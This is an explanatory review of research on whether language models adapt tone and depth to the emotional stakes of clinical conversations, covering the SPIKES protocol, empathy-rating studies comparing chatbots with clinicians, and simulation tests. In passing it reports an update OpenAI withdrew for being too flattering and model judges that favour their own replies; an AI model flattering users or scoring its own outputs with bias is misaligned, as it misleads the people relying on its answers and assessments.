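# Do Language Models Adjust Tone and Depth to the Emotional Stakes of Clinical Conversations?

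## Tone, depth and emotional stakes in clinical conversation

Clinical communication is the exchange between clinicians and patients about illness and care. It ranges from confirming the time of an appointment to telling a patient that a treatment has failed, and medical schools teach it as a distinct skill. In the past few years, patients have begun asking large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about symptoms and test results, and some clinicians have begun using the models to draft messages. Much of the research so far examines how kind the models' replies sound overall. Whether a model writes differently when a conversation turns grave is a separate question, and discussing it requires a few terms.

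The emotional stakes of a conversation are how threatening it is for the patient or the family. They are low when a patient asks for a prescription refill and high when the conversation is about a relapse or an expected death. Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, such as warm, neutral, cheerful or blunt. Depth is how much information a reply gives and how technical it is. Tone and depth can vary independently, since a reply can be warm and far too long, or short and cold. Register is the combination of tone, vocabulary and formality that suits a particular situation.

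The emotional stakes of medical news depend on the patient as well as the medical facts. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), the most widely used protocol for breaking bad news, defines bad news by its effect on how people see their future, and that effect depends on what they expected. A woman who thinks she has strained her back is likely to be shocked to learn that her breast cancer has returned. *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* (Egenberg, Lie and colleagues, 2025) notes that a normal blood test, though good news to the doctor, can upset a patient who had hoped it would explain the symptoms. A clinician or model that judges the stakes by topic alone will therefore misjudge some messages.

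### What a skilled clinician changes

Egenberg and colleagues interviewed fifteen experienced teachers of clinical communication from six countries. One would give a strep-throat result in a single short sentence, then pause before explaining the rest. News of a terminal cancer can open with an equally short sentence, but the clinician then slows down and gives less information at a time because, as another teacher observed, patients tend to forget what they hear after serious news. One teacher set the limit at about three sentences before the patient gets a turn to speak. Another remembered a student who delivered nine pieces of information without pausing.

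*Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information* cites a meta-analysis of 51 experiments in which acute stress impaired working memory and the ability to switch between ideas. The average effects were small, though moderate in the more rigorous studies. These findings give some support for dividing information into smaller parts, but they are weak grounds for withholding it. Baile and colleagues cite a 1982 survey of 1,251 Americans in which 96% wanted to know if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave.

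Clinicians also change their wording, choosing plainer words and acknowledging what the patient feels. Researchers have tested acknowledgement by showing people filmed consultations with and without supportive remarks from the doctor. According to *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, the supportive version lowered viewers' physical arousal more in one trial, as measured by skin conductance. Viewers of that version also remembered more, but there was no such gain in a second trial. Supportive remarks probably calm people, but their effect on memory is uncertain.

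In *Silence in Conversations About Advancing Pediatric Cancer*, Rockwell, Woods and colleagues (2022) analysed 49 recordings in which oncologists discussed a young patient's worsening cancer with the family. They counted 238 deliberate silences of five seconds or more, in 35 of the conversations. Of these, 103 came close to both painful news and some sign of shared feeling or understanding, and the longest of that group lasted 102 seconds. In one recording, the doctor told a parent that a cure was not expected, waited a minute, and then asked what the parent was thinking. Only six oncologists took part, all at one hospital, and the researchers did not test whether the silences helped families. A written reply cannot pause in this way, and the nearest equivalent is to stop early and let the patient respond.

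### The six steps of SPIKES

SPIKES sets an order for these changes. Baile and colleagues wrote it for oncologists, and other specialties have since adapted it. In *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, McCollom and Tsang (2026) call the original paper the most frequently accessed article in the history of the journal *The Oncologist*.

The protocol begins with the setting. The clinician finds a private room, sits down, silences the pager and lets the patient choose who else should be there. These steps set the tone before anyone mentions the illness, and a model that only exchanges text can do almost none of them. It is uncertain how much that matters. MDedge's *Communicating Bad News to Patients*, a summary for physicians, reports a systematic review that found no difference in distress between patients who heard bad news by phone and those who heard it in person.

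The clinician uses **perception** and **invitation** to decide how much depth to give. Under perception, the clinician asks what the patient already understands, for example why the doctors ordered a scan. The answer reveals the patient's vocabulary and any misunderstanding to correct. Under invitation, the clinician asks whether the patient wants to hear all the results or a sketch of them, with more time for the treatment plan. Some patients want very little information, which Baile and colleagues regard as a valid way of coping that may become more common as an illness gets worse.

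In the **Knowledge** step, the clinician gives the news. On depth, the clinician should give information in small portions, check understanding after each, and prefer "spread" to "metastasized". On tone, the clinician should warn the patient that bad news is coming, avoid bluntness, and never say that nothing more can be done, since pain relief and other goals remain.

The step on **emotions** is almost entirely about tone. The clinician notices the feeling, identifies it, works out its cause, and then says something that connects the feeling to its cause. In an example from Baile and colleagues, a patient cries on hearing that chemotherapy has not worked; the doctor moves closer, pauses, and says "I wish the news were better." The clinician waits until the feeling has eased before giving more information, so this step also determines when to go into more depth. At a 1998 meeting of cancer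 specialists, 52% of those polled expected this to be the hardest of the six steps.

In the **strategy and summary** step, the focus returns to depth. The clinician asks whether the patient is ready to discuss treatment and, if so, sets out the options and agrees on a plan with them. Tone still matters, because the clinician ties hope to what medicine can achieve, such as symptom control.

The SPIKES protocol rests on expert consensus more than on trials, as Baile and colleagues acknowledged. They evaluated their own workshops by how confident clinicians felt afterwards, rather than by what happened to patients. Patients interviewed for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* valued pauses and active listening, but some feared that a doctor who followed the script strictly would seem more distant. SPIKES is therefore good evidence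 of what clinicians think should change when the stakes rise, but weaker evidence of what helps, so a reply that follows all six steps could still be a bad one.

### Why a language model has a default style

A model's default style is how it writes when nothing in the prompt tells it how to write. Training shapes this style in stages. Developers first create a base model by training it on an enormous body of text, from which it learns to continue almost any kind of writing, including condolence letters and laboratory reports. In post-training, they show the model examples of good replies, collect people's ratings of competing replies, and adjust it to produce highly rated replies more often.

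Post-training has a large effect on style. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings to news articles, essays, stories and other texts. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 98.5% of the continuations by post-trained models and 9.2% of those by base models. None of the texts were clinical, and a detector measures how recognisable a style is, not how warm it is.

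A formula that Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out for the standard method helps to explain why the narrowing goes so far:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × reward)

The reward is a score learned from people's preferences, and β sets how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, but raters slightly prefer the more cheerful one, so its reward is 0.1 points higher. After training, the cheerful reply is 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 10 and about 148 times as likely if β is 50, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

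But the reward depends on the prompt as well as the reply, so if raters preferred short, plain replies in grave conversations and chattier ones elsewhere, training could teach a model to adjust its style to the conversation. A strong default also does not prove that a model cannot write differently. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a model's default behavior from how well it follows requests to depart from it, and they point out that a model can have a narrow default and still be fully steerable. Their experiments concerned cultural values, not tone.

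A product's style also depends on its system prompt, a standing text that the company places ahead of each conversation. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic asks for a warm tone and brief, focused answers, and rules out bullet points and other formatting in emotional chats. Simon Willison, a programmer who compared this prompt with the previous one, noted that the request for brevity was new. The formatting rule requires the model to adjust to the conversation, whereas the instruction to be warm applies everywhere. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public framework for how its models should behave, also allows cues in the conversation to override a style guideline without an explicit request.

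Models' default tone also changes over time, so any measurement of it applies only to the model and date tested. Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm* reports that during 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that users found too flattering, and later made GPT-5 warmer after complaints that it was cold.

### How researchers measure tone and depth

The most common measure is the empathy rating, a reader's score, usually from 1 to 5, for how empathetic a reply seems. The finding that chatbots outscore doctors on empathy rests largely on these ratings. In blinded ratings, readers do not know whether a person or a model wrote the reply. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025) is a typical vignette study, which uses invented cases instead of real care. Thirty people scored replies to nine scenarios for compassion. The replies came from ChatGPT 3.5, Claude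 and health professionals under the labels A, B and C. Longer replies usually scored higher. But communication teachers recommend giving less information at once when emotions run high, so raters who favor length may give lower scores to the shorter replies that a frightened patient could take in.

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure to score a clinician's empathy on ten behaviours, such as letting them tell their story and fully understanding their concerns. It was designed for patients to fill in just after a consultation, so an outsider working from a transcript has to guess at some of the answers.

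For depth, researchers often use readability formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"The cancer has spread" has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 0.7, and "The malignancy has metastasized" has one of 15.5. SPIKES also favors the plainer wording. But the brutal sentence "You are going to die" scores 0.5, because the formula measures only the length of words and sentences.

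Experts who code transcripts can record details that don't show up in a single score for a single reply, such as whether a clinician asked before telling or kept talking after the patient began to cry. Rockwell and colleagues wrote a codebook that defined each type of silence. Two analysts applied it independently to every recording, and colleagues settled the disagreements. Coding is slow, which keeps samples small.

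Because of that cost, many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that scores the replies of other models. Dierking and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-5.6-Luna rate free-form answers on a seven-point scale. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models favour their own replies and that rewriting those replies in another style weakens the bias, from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. This is a serious weakness for a study of tone, because style is what it measures. Small judges can also fail at more basic comparisons. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two families of small open models and found that, after post-training, they no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. Larger judges may well do better, but a study that relies on one should check its scores against those of human readers.

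### Average warmth and adjustment

Researchers can use any of these instruments to measure both average warmth and adjustment. Average warmth is a model's mean empathy rating across all the conversations tested. Adjustment is the change in its tone or depth between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations. For tone, this is the mean rating in high-stakes conversations minus the mean rating in low-stakes ones. The figures below are invented.

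| | Refill request | Relapse | Average warmth | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Model B | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Suppose Model A writes to everyone in the same warm way, while Model B is matter-of-fact about the refill and warm about the relapse. A test that uses only the relapse conversation gives both models 4.2, so it doesn't reveal the difference. If a test uses both conversations but reports only the average, Model A scores higher, and readers can't see that Model B adjusted its tone. A similar problem occurs with real models outside medicine. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared seven models in five registers and found that their ranking changed across registers, so a pooled score could hide the differences.

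Subtracting a model's low-stakes score from its high-stakes score can misrepresent how well it adjusts. On a five-point tone scale, a model that scores 4.8 on refill requests can gain at most 0.2, however well it handles a relapse. The same subtraction works for depth, using word counts or grade levels, but a negative result may be desirable because it means the model wrote less, or more plainly, when the stakes rose.

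A higher empathy score is not always better. Muthukumar notes that a response can be empathetic in one situation and inappropriate in another, and contrasts a minor bruise with a terminal illness. Some patients who ask about a refill only want to know when they can collect it. Model A's 4.2 on the refill request may reflect two sentences of sympathy that these patients would have to read past to find the answer.

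## The view that chatbots already communicate better than clinicians

The case for this view begins with a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where physicians answer medical questions for free, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three licensed health professionals compared the physician's reply with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which.

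Richter, Buszello and colleagues recount in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026) that the evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply 78.6% of the time. They gave 45.1% of the chatbot's replies at least 4 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's replies good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the physicians'. The chatbot's replies averaged 211 words, and the physicians' averaged 52.

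GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest. But other researchers have since repeated the comparison with different patients, specialties and raters, and most got a similar result.

### What the meta-analyses found

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for every study up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of language models and health professionals on questions from real patients. In 13 of the 15 studies they found, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the professionals. Dermatologists scored higher in the other two, which were both about skin conditions. Howcroft and colleagues contrasted this result with the Topol Review, a 2019 plan for technology in the UK's National Health Service, which had described empathy and compassion as qualities AI could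 not replicate.

Because the studies used different scales, Howcroft and colleagues converted each result into a standardized mean difference:

standardized mean difference = (mean chatbot rating − mean clinician rating) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Across the thirteen studies with suitable figures, chatbots scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, that is the difference between a clinician average of 3.0 and a chatbot average of about 3.9. Howcroft and colleagues translate it as roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

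If the ratings follow a bell curve, the same figure means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply has a 73% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clinician's reply. The calculation is Φ(0.87 ÷ √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A 73% chance is a large advantage, but the clinician's reply would still score higher more than a quarter of the time.

Individual results also varied widely, from −0.99 for dermatologists against GPT-3.5 to 2.08 for hospital staff answering complaints against GPT-4. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, but they varied enough that another similar study could plausibly find anything from about −0.1 to 2.1. The four GPT-3.5 studies averaged 0.51, with a confidence interval that included zero. Chatbots usually did better in these comparisons, but the pooled average is a poor guide to the size of their advantage in any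 particular clinic.

Richter and colleagues pooled four studies and found a larger difference, 1.02. This adds little independent support, because the earlier analysis already included three of the four studies. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the individual results. Those three studies had differences of 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15 in the earlier analysis, and the fourth, on inflammatory bowel disease, found almost no difference (3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the gastroenterologists on a five-point scale). A simple average of the four is about 0.6. Richter and colleagues had to estimate some of the statistics they needed, which may explain the discrepancy, and 0.87 is the safer figure to quote.

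Nearly all of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* extends it to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, again using health questions from Reddit. Assessors rated the physicians' replies worse than the models' on almost every criterion, including empathy. They were also more likely to say that a reply was not empathetic if it came from GPT-5 than if it came from Gemini, which fits the complaints of coldness that led OpenAI to adjust GPT-5's tone. Newer models are therefore not necessarily warmer. No published study appears to compare the models current in late 2026 with clinicians.

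### What the chatbots' replies contain

A rating shows that readers found a reply empathetic, but not why. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had eleven research assistants code the wording of both replies to 65 of the questions that Ayers and colleagues had used. The assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the replies, scored thirteen behaviours from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The table gives seven of these behaviours. Its last column is a standardized difference, which is positive where the chatbot's replies had more of the behaviour.

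| Behaviour | Chatbot | Physicians | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Validating feelings or expressing concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

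The chatbot did more of nearly everything that communication teachers recommend, and it was also less directive. This is good evidence that the high ratings reflect real features of the text. But the widest gap was that the chatbot's replies seemed less hurried, and the gaps in validation and reassurance were much smaller. On this forum, the chatbot's advantage came at least as much from seeming to have time for the patient as from expressing more feeling.

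One of the 65 questions came from a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta. The patient had read that people who don't get treatment in infancy live to 35 on average, and was terrified. ChatGPT expressed sympathy, called the anxiety understandable, explained the condition and its treatment, and suggested seeing a mental health professional. It never mentioned the figure of 35. The physician explained that the figure describes people who never get treated, that the patient had probably escaped the serious complications so far, and that sudden death was not a realistic fear. Under SPIKES, clinicians are supposed to connect a feeling to its cause, and here only the physician did so. We can't tell from one pair of answers how often this happens, but counting validating phrases would not reveal the difference.

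### Do physicians and patients agree?

Howcroft and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, none of which had the person who asked for help rate the answer. The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public, or patients standing in for that person. Whether chatbots communicate better with patients therefore depends partly on whether these raters judge replies as the people who asked would.

Some of the chatbots' best ratings have come from physicians. In *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) put 200 questions from the forum AskDocs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Six cancer specialists, two of them in palliative care, rated the chatbots' and forum physicians' replies blind. On a five-point scale for empathy, the physicians averaged 2.43, GPT-3.5 3.17, GPT-4 3.28 and Claude 3.62. The specialists also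 found the chatbots' replies easier to read, even though the two GPT models wrote one to two Flesch-Kincaid grade levels above the physicians.

In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), 45 people with current or past cancer later rated many of the same replies, each judging the answers to ten questions. They gave the forum physicians 2.01 for empathy, an early version of Claude 3.35, and its successor, Claude 2, 3.72. When the researchers had Claude 2 pick out the emotional words in the question before answering, its score rose to 4.11.

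Patients rated both Claude and the physicians slightly lower than the specialists did. On replies that both groups rated, Claude outscored the physicians by 1.34 points among patients and 1.27 among specialists, so patients favored the chatbot as strongly as the specialists did.

The study's scores do not measure Claude's default style, because Chen and colleagues told every version that it was an oncology professional whose goal was to write "high quality, empathetic, and readable responses". The forum physicians had no such instruction. The researchers planned to recruit 200 people but stopped at 45 because the difference was already large. Stopping early for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. Most of the 45 were white men over 65.

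The size of the advantage varies across other studies with patient raters. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, a German study from 2024, 64 patients gave GPT-4 an average of 4.18 for empathy and a panel of specialists 2.70. In an Italian study by Maida and colleagues, 1,133 people with multiple sclerosis compared GPT-3.5 with neurologists using the CARE measure, which runs from 10 to 50 points. ChatGPT scored only 1.38 points higher, a standardized difference of 0.15, so a random chatbot reply would outscore a random neurologist's about 54% of the time. This was the smallest of the results favoring chatbots that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, and the only one from a validated empathy scale, although the replies answered just four questions.

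Physicians and patients disagreed openly in a study of real messages between oncologists and their patients. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, obtained 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the patients' questions afresh. They sorted the consultations into patient education, such as explaining a symptom or a scan, and medical decisions, such as choosing a treatment. A panel of three oncologists and a panel of twenty people in treatment for cancer rated both sets of replies for empathy from 1 to 5. The counts of ratings that Bai and colleagues published give these averages:

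| Raters and type of question | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Oncologist panel, education | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Oncologist panel, decisions | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Patient panel, education | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Patient panel, decisions | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The oncologists on the panel rated GPT-4 as more empathetic than their colleagues on both education and decision questions. The patients saw little difference on education questions but found the physicians far more empathetic on decision questions. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists gave credit for extras such as comfort, lifestyle advice and reminders about check-ups, while patients had trouble finding the key information among them. If so, patients can find a long, considerate reply unhelpful even when professionals see it as kind.

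Another explanation is that the patients' empathy ratings partly measured confidence in the advice. The patients found 93% of the physicians' replies on decisions at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. In Ruben and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of trust, quality and liking also followed the same pattern as their ratings of empathy. Readers may not separate a reply's empathy from their general approval of it.

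More empathetic replies can still be less useful. Richter and colleagues describe a Chinese study of questions about autism in which ChatGPT received the highest empathy ratings, yet the evaluators preferred the physicians' replies 46.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 34.9%, and thought the physicians' replies were more useful. In the German study, physicians flagged a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful, but the patients still rated those answers highly. Whether chatbots communicate better depends partly on whether patients get sound information, which an empathy score does little to measure.

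### When readers know who wrote the reply

Most of these ratings were blinded, but patients often know whether a person or a chatbot wrote a reply, since they open the chatbot themselves or see a notice from their hospital. Researchers have therefore varied the stated author separately from the text.

Ruben and colleagues showed 1,454 American adults one question and one reply each, and told them, sometimes falsely, that a physician or a chatbot had written the reply. Replies written by ChatGPT averaged 3.65 for empathy when labeled as a physician's and 3.30 when labeled as a chatbot's. Replies written by physicians averaged 2.58 and 2.33. The actual author made a difference of about one point, and the label about 0.3. Participants were biased against chatbots, but they still rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic than physicians' when both were labeled correctly.

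*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern, with smaller effects, among 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. GPT-3.5 drafted the AI replies, and physicians lightly edited them. On five-point scales, respondents were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI replies than with those of human clinicians, and felt 0.43 points more cared for. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming their clinician as the author. More than three-quarters were satisfied whichever label they saw.

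Whether a reply is labeled as human or AI may matter more when its wording is emotional. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. Participants who believed a human had written their reply found it more empathetic and supportive than did those who knew AI had written it. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasized shared feeling and care. Even among people who were told the author was human, those who suspected that AI had helped gave lower ratings.

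Sympathy such as "I'm so sorry, this must be devastating" probably depends more on who is speaking than an instruction such as "take this with food" does. If so, an honest AI label would do the most harm in grave conversations, where sympathy is most needed. But Rubin and colleagues studied emotional support in general, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* against assuming that the findings carry over to clinical care. The Duke survey tested this possibility in a clinical setting, and the label made no more difference to a message about possible cancer than to one about a refill, but Cavalier and colleagues note that their sample may have been too small to detect such an effect.

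None of this overturns the case for chatbots. In both experiments that compared human and AI writing under different labels, the label reduced the AI's advantage by less than half.

### How good were the clinicians in the comparison?

A more serious problem is that the chatbots were compared with physicians on AskDocs, who were answering strangers, unpaid and often briefly, without medical records or an ongoing relationship to maintain. Ruben and colleagues, whose own study depends on these replies, say the replies probably do not represent how physicians treat their patients.

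Three of the studies in Howcroft and colleagues' calculations used questions from Reddit, and the chatbots' advantage in those was 0.97, 1.44 and 1.91. In only two of the 15 studies did health professionals answer their own patients with access to their records. One, on messages to internal medicine clinics, found an advantage of 0.48 for GPT-4. The other was the dermatology study, in which physicians beat GPT-3.5 by 0.99. The chatbots' lead shrank or reversed when the clinicians knew the patient, as one would expect if hurried replies had inflated it, but two studies are far too few for a firm conclusion, especially as they tested different models.

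However, people sometimes prefer chatbots' messages even to those of skilled human communicators. Richter and colleagues also describe four experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, with a total of 556 participants, in which people rated supportive messages from GPT-4 as more compassionate than those of expert human counselors, even when they knew which messages came from AI. The counselors were trained in this kind of communication, so haste or indifference is unlikely to explain the result. These experiments are the best evidence that the chatbots' advantage is more than an artefact of Reddit, although the messages were not about medical care.

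*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared ChatGPT with physicians from a professional service that advises on medication. Evaluators judged the quality of the physicians' information to be much higher, and they found factual errors in three to eight times as many of ChatGPT's answers as of the physicians'. A model that outperforms volunteers on a forum can therefore still do worse than specialists at work. Most of the questions came from other physicians, so the study has little bearing on tone.

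#### Length

Longer replies tend to get higher empathy ratings, so part of the chatbots' advantage could come from word count alone. In one study of questions about breast reconstruction, ChatGPT's full replies scored significantly higher than those of surgeons and their staff, but its brief replies did not.

The studies by Chen and colleagues suggest that length explains only part of the chatbots' higher ratings. In the 2024 study, the researchers asked the models to keep to the physicians' average of 125 words. Claude's replies ran to 198 words, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the target, at 136 and 140, and still scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the physicians for empathy. In the study with cancer patients, Claude 2 wrote shorter replies than its predecessor and received higher ratings.

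In that study, each additional 100 words in the older Claude's replies went with a rating about half a point higher. The model's replies averaged 93 words longer than the physicians', so at that rate length would account for about 0.5 of the 1.3-point gap between their ratings. This estimate assumes that the extra words caused the higher ratings. They may not have, because a question that calls for sympathy may also call for a longer answer. Even if they did, most of the gap would remain unexplained.

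#### Single replies and live care

Almost every comparison uses a single question and a single written answer, which leaves out nods, silences and other nonverbal signs of concern. The format also penalizes anyone who prefers to ask questions before giving information. Ruben and colleagues excluded 12 of the original 195 replies because they contained requests for more information, which implied that the conversation had continued. A clinician's reply that began with a question, as SPIKES advises, might therefore have been excluded.

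One of the few results from longer exchanges favors clinicians. The study of inflammatory bowel disease that found no overall difference in empathy also included excerpts from consultations with several turns. Evaluators rated ChatGPT's responses in these excerpts as less empathetic than the gastroenterologists' and worse overall. Richter and colleagues report that this may be because the model misses emotional cues as they develop over several turns.

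Evidence from live care is thin. The only randomized trial among the 15 studies took place at the reception desk of a Chinese hospital, where a system based on GPT-3.5 answered patients' spoken questions while nurses supervised. Raters who later read the transcripts scored the system 0.79 standard deviations higher on empathy than nurses working alone. But the nurses could correct the system's replies, so the score reflects the combined work of the nurses and the model. Most questions at a reception desk are also unlikely to be about serious matters.

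Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a more recent study in which Google's AMIE chatbot interviewed patients before urgent primary care visits at a Boston hospital, while physicians watched every chat. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, and doctors who read the transcript before the visit found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits. However, the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a clinician would have communicated better or worse.

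*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts for patient messages, reports that clinicians in live hospital pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. They may have had good reasons unrelated to tone, such as drafts that lacked facts about the patient. But the finding is some evidence against the idea that the drafts were already better than what clinicians would write.

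### Low-stakes and high-stakes messages

Even a fair comparison of average warmth would not show whether chatbots adjust to the emotional stakes. Howcroft and colleagues grouped their results by model, not by how serious the questions were. The chatbots' advantage was 2.08 in a study of complaints to a hospital and 0.23 in a study of questions about lupus, but the two studies also had different clinicians, raters and scales, so the difference can't be attributed to the stakes alone.

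The Duke survey came closest to a direct test. Cavalier and colleagues wrote three patient messages of increasing seriousness: a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a question about a scan that might show cancer. Each respondent saw all three over three weeks. The researchers report that people preferred the AI's replies regardless of topic, which counts against the idea that chatbots do well only on routine matters.

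The survey can't show more than that about adjustment. Each topic had only one AI reply and one human reply, so a quirk in one reply could look like an effect of seriousness. The researchers asked how satisfied and cared for people felt, but didn't measure how the tone or depth of the replies changed. In their planned tests, they checked whether seriousness changed the effect of the label, not whether it changed the AI's lead over the clinicians. Either a model with one fixed style or a model that adapted well could have produced these results.

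The results are less encouraging for the cancer messages that Bai and colleagues collected. Physicians' average empathy rating was higher for messages about decisions than for messages about education, by 0.2 points with the patient panel and 0.7 with the oncologist panel. GPT-4's was lower by 1.1 and 0.6 points. The two panels disagreed about who was more empathetic overall, but they agreed on the direction of both differences.

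The categories do not measure stakes, so this result does not show that GPT-4 failed to adjust to higher ones. An explanation of a scan may reveal a relapse, while a decision about treatment may be routine. The physicians also had an advantage on decisions that was unrelated to tone, because they often knew the patient's history, whereas GPT-4 had only what the patient had typed and could not ask for more. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer described persistent back pain. GPT-4 attributed the pain to muscles, when a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. A reply like that could seem uncaring to someone with cancer, even if it was warmly worded.

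## The view that models adapt to the patient

Few of the comparisons with clinicians varied the patient, but two simulation studies from 2025 did. One varied how anxious the patients were, and the other varied their diagnosis. The scores for the models' replies changed in both studies, and these results are the main evidence that models adapt to the person and the illness.

### Anxious and deflective patients in DischargeSim

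*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated conversations in which a clinician explains to a patient leaving hospital what to do at home. One language model played the clinician, and another, GPT-4o-mini, played the patient. The cases were based on 49 real discharge notes. Each simulated patient had high or low health literacy, one of three levels of education, and an emotional style that was neutral, anxious or deflective, meaning that the patient avoids the subject.

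The clinician model had access to the full discharge record. It covered six topics, including the diagnosis, the medication and the warning signs that should prompt a return to hospital, with up to five turns on each topic except medication, which had no limit. The researchers expected it to adapt its language to the patient and use six communication strategies, including responding to emotions, so the test did not measure default style alone. The model then wrote a discharge summary, and the simulated patient took a multiple-choice exam about its own care. A model judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored the conversation and the summary from 1 to 5.

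The researchers tested 18 models in the clinician's role, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, along with two families of open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. To compare emotional styles, they calculated a relative difference for each score:

relative difference = (score with anxious patients − score with deflective patients) ÷ score with deflective patients

A model that scored 3.0 with deflective patients and 3.3 with anxious ones would have a relative difference of 0.10, or 10%.

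Models' responses to anxious patients consistently scored higher on human-centered communication, which includes empathy, and on language and strategy. Scores for factual accuracy and completeness barely changed. Yao, Sun and colleagues conclude that models often adapt their tone and strategy when a patient is emotional. They don't report the average size of the change, so it is hard to tell whether a patient would notice it.

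The steady factual scores are less informative than they seem because the judge scored accuracy and completeness on the written summary, but empathy on the conversation. The summary also had its own language score, which covered how well it suited the patient, and this barely changed either. There is therefore little sign that the models gave anxious patients a better-suited summary to take home.

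### Did the wording change, or only the score?

The judge is instructed to assess whether the clinician shows awareness of the patient's emotional state, so the same sentence can earn different scores with different patients. Yao, Sun and colleagues published two sample conversations about the same back operation, with Qwen models of different sizes. Both models told the patient "we're here to support you every step of the way", although the patient sounds calm in both. A judge could mark that sentence down as a stock phrase if the patient is calm, but reward it if the patient is frightened.

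Anxious patients also mention more worries than deflective patients do, which gives the model more chances to be reassuring. A model that reassured anyone who mentioned a worry, always in the same words, would therefore score higher with anxious patients. It would be responding to the patient, but without changing its register.

A better test would be to send a model the same message with and without an emotional cue and compare the wording of the replies. Experts who directly coded models' tone found a mostly neutral style, which the next section discusses.

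#### Why did larger models shift less?

Within the Qwen family, larger models' scores differed less between anxious and neutral patients. For strategy, the correlation between model size and this difference was −0.91. Yao, Sun and colleagues suggest that small models overreact to emotion, while larger ones respond in a more calibrated way. But we would also expect a small difference from a model that writes to everyone in the same style.

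Some of the pattern may arise because the same point gain is a larger percentage of a lower score. Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 2.88 for strategy and Qwen2.5-72B averaged 3.93, so a rise of 0.2 points would be about 7% for the small model and 5% for the large one. The large model also had less room to improve, since the judge was told that scores of 4.0 or above should be extremely rare.

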